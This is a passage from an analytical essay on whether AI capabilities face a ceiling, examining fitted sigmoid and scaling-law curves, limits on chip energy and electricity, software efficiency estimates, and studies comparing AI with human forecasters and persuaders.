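C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how steeply the score rises with ability. C has no upper limit, although the score can never exceed 100 per cent. For example, on a benchmark with a = 1 and D = 0, three models with abilities of 0, 2.4 and 4.8 score 50, 92 and 99 per cent. The two steps in ability are equal, but the first adds 42 points and the second adds only 7. On a harder benchmark with D = 4.8 and the same a, the models score 1, 8 and 50 per cent, so the stronger two are easy to tell apart. If enough models take both tests, a tracker can place all of them on one scale.

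The Epoch Capabilities Index is a scale of this kind. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led it with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. One overall score can hide quite different rates of progress, since on separate versions of the index GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

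An index with no maximum score is a better place to look for a ceiling on ability than a single benchmark. The index would flatten if AI progress stopped, and it is much less likely to flatten just because models had reached the top of one benchmark. But faulty questions can still distort it. If 5 per cent of a test's questions are faulty, a model that solves 99 per cent of the sound ones scores 94 per cent. With a = 1, the formula then puts the model's ability at 2.8 units above the test's difficulty instead of 4.6. For a model that solves 90 per cent of the sound questions, the underestimate is only 0.4 units. Because the underestimate is largest for the strongest models, an index that relies on nearly saturated tests can show a slowdown when progress hasn't slowed.

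The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests, just as METR needs longer tasks. Such tests are becoming difficult to write. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a May 2026 article on the end of classic reasoning benchmarks, which argues that new ones cannot be text-only, short, easy to grade and still harder for AI than for human experts all at once.

Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks consist of problems that nobody has solved. In September 2026, it announced one with 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. An AI system must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The benchmark has no answer key, so an error in the key can't cause a correct proof to be marked wrong, although someone could still mistranslate a problem into Lean. The maximum score is still 68, and some of the problems may be too hard for any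 current human or machine method.

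## Training curves: where a fitted ceiling can predict well

Trends in benchmark scores and time horizons span AI systems that differ in size, data and training method, so it is hard to tell what drives them. A single training run is much simpler because the developer fixes the model and the method, adds computing power, and measures the result at regular intervals. Under these conditions, fitted ceilings have predicted later results well.

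### A sigmoid in training compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by reinforcement learning on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems as a test. After every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times, and the average share of correct attempts was its pass rate, R. They fitted the curve

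R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around that point. The formula is a logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time.

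The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to its data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, and the pass rate did level off near 65 per cent. Khatri and colleagues repeated a smaller run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most 1.5 percentage points, so they treat differences of up to 2 points as noise.

Although the forecast covered a doubling of compute, little of the curve was left to predict. With the fitted constants (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. The extrapolated part of the curve therefore covered at most 3 points of pass rate. A much larger model gave a similar result. The fit used its first 16,000 hours, when it had already made 90 per cent of its gain, and the run continued to 45,000. Both fits used at least nine tenths of the curve, more than the half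 that Modis's rule requires.

The choice of formula mattered even this late in the run. Developers usually fit a power law to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For the pass rate, that would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. Fitted to the same data, the power law put the ceiling at 100 per cent and the sigmoid put it at 64.5 per cent. When the data from before 5,000 hours were left out, the power law's estimate fell to 74 per cent and the sigmoid's did not change. The rest of the run matched the sigmoid, which is better evidence for it than a high r².

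### Ceilings that moved

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, much of it to find out how the details of training affect the curve. Several changes raised the ceiling:

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer answers (limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 61% | 64.5% |
| More answers per training step (2,048 instead of 768) | 61% | 64.5% |
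| A larger model | 61% | 71% |

The first row is from an early version of the method, and the others start from the finished one. The formula that turns rewards into changes to the model also moved the ceiling a lot in the early tests. Other choices, such as how to average over answers of different lengths, how to rescale the rewards, and whether to penalise long answers, mainly changed the speed.

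Methods that improved quickly at first were not always the best in the long run. Training with longer answers was slower at first, with a C_mid of 11,272 hours instead of 2,542, but later overtook the standard version. A developer who compared the two after a short run would have picked the one with the lower ceiling.

It is not always clear whether a training choice affects the ceiling or the speed. Khatri and colleagues write in their summary that the scheme for passing updated models to the machines that generate answers affects mainly speed, but in an appendix they write that it affects the ceiling. When they removed components from the finished method one at a time, the ceiling stayed within the 2-point margin every time, even without the more precise arithmetic that had added 9 points earlier. So the effect of a component depends on the rest of the method. The 52 per cent ceiling was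 a real plateau for one way of training, like the plateau in American male mortality before 1968, and it disappeared when the developers changed how the computer rounded numbers.

### Before the curve bends

Forecasters would like to know the ceiling well before a curve is nine tenths of the way up. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether early data could reveal it, using two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and one on mathematics with some programming. They fitted the sigmoid to the first 200 steps, along with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted almost perfectly (average r² above 0.99). They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

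Cheng and colleagues explain why both formulas fit well by showing that a straight line closely approximates the middle of the sigmoid over a limited range. The early data therefore could not show which run would level off. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics, the main subject of the training.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with models of different sizes in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. The data determined a usable sigmoid only for the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters. For the larger models, they fitted a straight line and did not estimate a ceiling.

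Sigmoids also describe how agents improve while they work. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance let agents spend at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, with feedback on their attempts. Progress on single tasks was irregular, but the average score followed a sigmoid in the logarithm of time. A sigmoid fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error below one point for all five models. A Weibull curve with an adjustable ceiling fitted nearly as well, with a typical error of 0.404 points compared with the sigmoid's 0.390.

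The two formulas can give nearly the same forecast for the next few hours and still imply very different ceilings. In an invented example, an agent's average score after t hours is 100/(1 + (12/t)^0.7), which reaches 50 points at 12 hours and has a ceiling of 100. The Weibull curve 70.65 × (1 − exp(−0.2376 t^0.6618)) stays within about 0.1 points of that score from half an hour to 12 hours, but its ceiling is about 71. By 72 hours the curves have reached 78 and 69 points, so a longer run would distinguish them.

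### The loss that no model can remove

In the first stage of training, a language model's loss falls toward a floor rather than rising toward a ceiling. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. For a single token, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of loss), and a probability of one gives a loss of zero.

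Text is never fully predictable. Where a writer might equally well continue with either of two words, no model can average less than 0.69 nats. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this unavoidable part as a constant, E:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A and B are constants unrelated to those of the sigmoid. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E.

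Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs and put E at 1.69. Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a published chart, repeated the fit and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The same fault produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

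The two sets of constants give these losses:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Hoffmann and colleagues | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.69 | 1.82 |

For the smallest model, the two fits predict the same loss to two decimals, although their floors differ by 0.12. The data term makes up the difference, at 0.48 in the original fit (β = 0.285) and 0.36 in the re-fit (β = 0.366). With a lower floor, the terms that shrink must account for more of the measured loss, so they must shrink more slowly to match the same runs.

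This trade-off can arise even when the program works correctly. Suppose the true loss is 1.8 + 0.8/x^0.30 and the data run from x = 1 to x = 100. The curve 1.7 + 0.889/x^0.238 stays within 0.014 of the true loss over that range, a difference of well under 1 per cent. At x = 1,000,000, the true loss is 1.81, but the other curve gives 1.73.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for such alternatives in four published sets of training runs. For each set, they found curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. At that scale, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1 per cent of the best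 possible fit still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

The Delphi models from the open research project Marin, one of the four sets, are also the best example of successful extrapolation. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, researchers registered a forecast of the largest run's loss in advance, using smaller runs with at most one three-hundredth of its compute. The forecast came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss.

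The two results are compatible, because the loss changes very slowly near the floor. With the re-fitted constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about five times the compute to lower its loss by 2 per cent. A small error in the loss can therefore correspond to a large error in compute. The Delphi forecast also concerned a single point on the curve, and such a forecast can be accurate even when the fitted ceiling is wrong. Pearl and Reed, for example, forecast two censuses well with a curve whose ceiling was far too low.

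Estimates of E become more reliable once the curve starts to flatten, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). That study compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs of small models. The fits agreed well near the data, but their values of E varied widely.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) give the newest estimate, 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. They measured the loss on web pages from August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on the text. At roughly four bytes per token, their estimate is about 1.3 nats per token, well below both earlier values. The comparison is loose because the text and the models are different.

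E may not depend on the text alone. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines it as the unpredictability of the source, which no model could beat, but reports a higher E for diffusion models, which generate text by refining many words at once, than for models that write one token at a time. A floor set only by the text would be the same for both, so the fitted constant probably also reflects the method or the way it is scored.

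The uncertainty in E did little harm to Hoffmann and colleagues' purpose, which was to decide how to divide a fixed budget between a larger model and more text. Following their analysis, they built a model a quarter the size of an earlier one, Gopher, and trained it on four times as much text. The new model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher. The faulty constants would have implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the re-fit gives about 20, which is the ratio they used. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the advice on dividing the budget holds up under various changes to the analysis.

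### A floor on loss and a ceiling on ability

E measures how unpredictable text is to a perfect predictor, not the point where language models stop improving. If a text reports the roll of a fair die, the best possible loss on that number is 1.79 nats, however intelligent the model. But a proof or a working program may contain many tokens that an able enough reader could work out from what came before. A model whose loss reached E would predict all of these as well as possible, which is far better than people can.

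The average loss also gives very little weight to the hardest parts of a text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult problem, and that a better model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 1 to 99 per cent. The loss on that token falls by 4.6 nats, but the average falls by only 0.0005, about one sixtieth of the standard error in the re-fitted E. A model could go from failing nearly all such problems to solving nearly all of them with no visible change in the curve.

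*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that scores on a multiple-choice benchmark can saturate while the loss keeps improving. Reinforcement learning can also raise a model's pass rate in mathematics without making it better at predicting web pages, so the floor on the pretraining loss does not limit the gains from reinforcement learning.

### What the fits require, and where they break

The successful forecasts depended on conditions that a developer can control. The method stayed fixed, compute was the only input that changed during a run, and each curve had dozens of measurements. Khatri and colleagues could also repeat a run to see how much of the result was chance. The sigmoid for AI time horizons had none of these advantages. Its 15 points came from 15 different models, its input was the date, and nobody can repeat the period from 2019 to 2025 to see how much of the trend was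 chance.

Training can become unstable even in controlled runs, as it did after 6,000 GPU-hours when Khatri and colleagues tried a well-known earlier method. Such failures often came when the model's answers grew so long that more than a tenth were cut off. The fitted sigmoid can only rise or level off, so it cannot represent a collapse.

More commonly, the curve changes its slope. Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe many training curves as a few power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend, their formula is

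y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the loss or error rate, x is compute, data or model size, and a is the limit. The bend lies at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. Well below d, the bracketed term is almost exactly 1, so the exponent is c₀. Well above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, so the curve falls faster if c₁ is positive and flattens if c₁ is negative.

Caballero and colleagues report that the formula extrapolates well, but no formula can locate a bend that has not yet affected the data. With f = 0.25 and c₁ = 0.2, the bend changes the shrinking part of the loss by only 0.0005 per cent a tenth of the way to d, which is too little for any realistic measurement to detect. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats such extrapolations as inherently uncertain and proposes forecasting a range of curves instead of one.

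Even without a sharp bend, the standard formula can fail when it is fitted to too limited a selection of runs. Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted Hoffmann's formula to a large published collection of runs and tested it on runs far outside the fitted range. Its error on these distant runs was four times as large when they fitted it to only an L-shaped selection from the collection. A formula with one more constant, which lets the effects of model size and data interact, had less than a sixth of that error when fitted to the same selection. With the full collection, the two formulas predicted the distant runs about equally well.

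## Limits derived from causes: bodies, chips, power and tasks

The fitted ceilings of training runs held because the developers kept the method fixed, but a fitted curve doesn't explain why a method stops improving where it does. A limit can also be derived from its causes. AI has no body and so lacks the biological ceiling that humans have, but chips, electricity and the tasks themselves could all limit it. People who object to drawing lessons from mortality most often argue from causes too, but they consider only the body when they conclude that AI has no ceiling.

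### What biology says about a limit to life

In 2005, the Society of Actuaries described the two camps in the lifespan debate. Leonard Hayflick, Olshansky, Carnes and Fries expected life expectancy in the United States to stay below about 85 until 2060, while Vaupel, Wilmoth and others expected it to rise much higher.

The biological case for a limit starts with the body's design, which hardly changes. A child born in 2000 has practically the same genes as one born in 1900, so the twentieth century's gains in lifespan came from better living conditions and medicine. The body also loses function with age. The heart, lungs, kidneys and muscles have spare capacity in youth, and as it shrinks, an infection that a 30-year-old barely notices can kill a 90-year-old.

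Evolution does little to prevent this decline. Natural selection removes a gene variant that kills its carriers at 15, because they leave no children, but it barely acts on one that kills at 80, which hardly changes how many children its carriers have. Selection can even favour a variant that helps in youth and does harm later. As a result, the body can outlast its reproductive years, but little in it has evolved to keep it running much longer.

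This explains well why longer life is hard to achieve, but it does not give a maximum age, because selection weakens gradually with age and does not switch off at 85 or 125. Measurements of the body's decline do not give one either unless someone chooses a formula. Suppose an organ has all its capacity at age 30 and 40 per cent of it at 80. If it loses the same amount every year, it has nothing left at 113. If it loses the same percentage every year, it still has 22 per cent at 113 and never reaches zero.

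The same design has also produced very different lifespans, since record life expectancy for women nearly doubled between 1840 and 2000.

Changing the design itself would be much harder. Scientists quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Back to Debating Limits to Human Life Span Again* (2022) argue that raising the maximum lifespan would mean imitating the evolution of very long-lived species, which might involve millions of genetic variants. They call this "an impossible quest". Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for treatments against ageing, accepts that there is a limit in practice but says it would move if medicine repaired the damage behind ageing. Both sides think the limit depends on the body's design, but they disagree about how hard that design is to change. Both camps of forecasters in 2005 avoided the issue by assuming that nobody would modify the basic processes of ageing.

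### One model and a succession of models

A single trained model is the closest thing in AI to an organism of fixed design, because its parameters stay the same after training unless the developer trains it again. Users can give it better tools or more attempts, much as medicine can help a body. The gains may shrink, as GPT-5's did on FrontierMath with each doubling of the number of runs. Unlike a body, a model does not age, so a copy of the same file, run in the same way, will work as well in ten years as it does today.

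AI developers change the architecture, training data and training method from one model to the next, and they keep the changes that improve performance. They select directly for the abilities that benchmarks measure, whereas evolution selects only weakly for survival at age 90. The human equivalent would be a population in which every generation received a new genome chosen for long life.

This removes the main biological reason to expect a common ceiling. A limit on today's model need not apply to its successor, and scores from different models do not describe how any one system ages or grows. This objection does not apply to ceilings fitted to a single model or training method.

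Successive models still have much in common, however. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that one architecture, the transformer, has dominated AI for most of the past decade despite well-known limitations. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, in which new ideas broke through less easily in fields that published more papers. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years. If researchers concentrate on one design, its ceiling will matter for longer than the pace of new releases suggests.

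Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They look for limits in how fast people adopt AI and in particular kinds of task.

### The energy cost of one operation

Every AI model so far has run on chips that turn electricity into heat. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many operations chips built with CMOS, the standard technology for digital chips, could ever perform per joule of energy. An operation here is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers.

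Nearly all the unavoidable energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one transistor switch, and N is the number of switches per operation. Each switch is assumed to charge one wire, with length L and capacitance C per metre, at a supply voltage V. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range of values that an ideal chip might reach:

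| Quantity | Range | Effect of the range on energy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 0.03 to 1 attojoule | 33-fold |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | 100-fold |
| Capacitance per metre (C) | 20 to 200 picofarads | 10-fold |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 15-fold |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 36-fold |

The range for Q starts from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is about 0.003 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). A reliable transistor needs at least ten times as much.

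The range for N comes from circuit design. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at any one time, so the minimum is 30. The upper value allows for control circuits and more frequent switching. The theoretical minimum voltage is 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubt that complex circuits could work at that level. Today's chips need about 0.7 volts.

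If every quantity is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, the transistors use 52 attojoules per operation and the wires use 55, which allows about 9 quadrillion operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew thousands of random combinations from the ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 quadrillion. Their estimate is lower because a high value for either the transistors or the wires is enough to make the total energy per operation high.

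That estimate is for 4-bit numbers. Arithmetic on 16-bit numbers takes about sixteen times the energy, so the limit falls to 290 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performed 1.4 trillion, so the limit allows a 207-fold improvement. That figure is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take 21 years, from 2023 to 2044. The trend would end in the late 2030s with the lower figure and in about 2050 with the higher one.

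Even this limit applies to only one design, which excludes optical connections, analogue circuits and reversible computing, in which a circuit recovers most of its energy instead of losing it as heat. An earlier limit also applied only to a particular technology. In 2005 the engineer Michael Frank estimated that the technology of the time could perform at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 88 billion, if we convert its figure to 64 bits by the same rule. Frank's limit may have been right for the chips of 2005, but it would have been a poor forecast for chips eighteen years later.

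### More electricity

A limit on operations per joule does not limit the total number of operations, because developers can use more electricity, but the electricity supply is limited too. Power stations worldwide now generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average, so a one-gigawatt data centre full of H100s could increase its power use about 3,500-fold before it used all of that. Together with the 207-fold gain in efficiency, that allows about 720,000 times as much computing.

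Nobody would devote the entire supply to AI, so the real limit is lower unless the supply grows. Computing power would reach even this extreme figure in 19 to 20 years if it doubled every year, and in a little under ten if it doubled every six months. Its growth must therefore slow within a few decades on any technology of this kind, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the slowdown next year.

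Cost may constrain computing before physical limits do. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in August 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free, computing would be only eleven times cheaper. If efficiency also reached their estimated limit, the electricity for the same work would cost about $15, and computing would be roughly 2,200 times cheaper than in 2023. Any further fall would require cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

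To turn any of these figures into a ceiling on what AI can do, a forecaster has to know how ability rises with computing power, and the only guides to that are fitted curves. The ceiling is therefore subject to the uncertainty of those curves, however carefully someone has derived the limit on chips.

### How far software could improve

Better software gets more ability out of the same chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tried to estimate how far AI software is from its effective limits. They used the efficiency of the human brain as a reference point and interviewed people about ways software might surpass it. The interviewees guessed the size of each gain, and reviewers then checked the results. One reviewer suggested there might be further fundamental improvements, and the estimate allows for them.

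The paper calls these estimates "especially speculative". In a later discussion, one of the two agreed that the real uncertainty was much larger than the range in their simulations, and that very large gains were more likely than the simulations implied. The estimates are weak because nobody can yet measure the efficiency of an ideal learning program, whereas an engineer can measure the voltage of a chip and compare it with the range that Ho and colleagues assumed.

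This uncertainty makes the date of any slowdown hard to predict. If software became ten times as efficient every two years, it would reach a limit of 10,000-fold improvement in eight years and a limit of trillionfold improvement in 24. There is so little data that experts could reasonably disagree by this much.

The pace of AI progress need not stay constant either. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider what happens once AI systems can design more capable AI systems. Progress might then accelerate, which would bring AI to any given limit sooner but would not raise the limit.

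### Forecasting and chance

Some limits come from the task, and redesigning the AI doesn't remove them. Where an outcome depends partly on chance, even a perfect forecaster will make errors. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected error is

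p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If an event has a true probability of 70 per cent, a perfect forecast has an expected error of 0.21 and a forecast of 60 per cent has one of 0.22. A forecaster who is ten percentage points off can therefore reduce the expected error by only 0.01.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who forecast geopolitical events, such as elections, are already close to this minimum, which they call "irreducible error". They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters, particularly teams with simple automated tools.

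When they wrote this, AI was still well behind. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its best AI bots with a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores relative to the professionals, where zero means equal performance:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
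| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The difference in the summer of 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The best individuals still did a little better than the best bots, and four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. The professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

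Other comparisons put AI about level with the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. AI did especially well on questions generated from economic and other data series, where 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, where the professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

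*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. An AI then won the cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

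Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, though AI has closed almost the whole gap in about a year. If people are near the minimum error, the bots' scores should now stay close to zero. But a score rising past the human level is also close to zero as it passes. The change between the spring and summer of 2026 was too small to show whether the scores are levelling off or still rising, and several more seasons may be needed.

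Some independent evidence suggests that little room for improvement remains. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price with the question. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that as of August 2026 none of the benchmark's forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. The price's error may be near the minimum, or everyone may be relying on the same public information.

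The minimum expected error also depends on what the forecaster knows. If a private voter survey raised the probability of a candidate's victory from 70 to 95 per cent, the expected error of a perfect forecast would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05. An AI that found and combined more evidence than people can read would have a lower minimum than they do. Chance does limit forecasting accuracy, but human performance is an uncertain guide to where that limit lies.

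In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) already regards AI as at least as good as the best human forecasters on traditional questions. He considers it an open question how well this ability carries over to conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Persuasion and the speed of writing

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion has no obvious minimum error to calculate, so the case for a limit depends on the belief that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be.

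Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against several groups of people in about 19,000 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. They chose the topics and could prepare in advance, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts, compared with a chat about something unrelated, were:

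| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

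The AI's advantage in written persuasion came almost entirely from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Human slowness mattered here, although Narayanan and Kapoor had considered it irrelevant in most areas.

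So people were not near the limit of persuasion, but the experiments did not test Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction, which concerned harmful or personally demanding actions. Changing an opinion in a survey requires no sacrifice. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly ruled out charitable giving as evidence because people often give willingly. Still, the general argument behind their prediction now looks weaker.

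Lasting persuasion may have a much lower ceiling than immediate persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

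The amount a reader can absorb could set another limit. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, so tripling the number of claims went with a gain of about four points. Across people and AI, the effect rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of claims. That trend has no upper limit, but readers have limited attention, and the experiments did not look for the point at which more claims stop helping.

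### Checking the parts of a limit

A ceiling derived from causes can still be wrong. Bourgeois-Pichat's limits to life expectancy were too low partly because deaths from heart disease, which he had treated as unavoidable, later fell. But other demographers could see which assumption had failed and by how much. Pearl and Reed's population limit had no such assumption to examine, because they derived it from the whole curve at once.

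An analyst can check the limit on chips in the same way. The number of switches per operation has the widest range of any quantity in the formula, and it affects the energy of both transistors and wires. If engineers halved the smallest practical number of switches, the limit on operations per joule would double. If they could not get the voltage below 0.3 volts, the wires would need at least nine times as much energy as at 0.1 volts. The analyst can revise the estimate after such a discovery without waiting for efficiency to stop improving.

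But these limits are usually too distant to help forecast the next few years. New models could contradict the sigmoid fitted to AI time horizons within months, but there may be no comparable test of the estimated limit on chips until the 2040s. Chip efficiency doubles every 2.7 years. Over that period, time horizons would grow about 500-fold at their recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Most of that growth would have to come from better software, more chips and more spending, whose limits are either less certain or further away.
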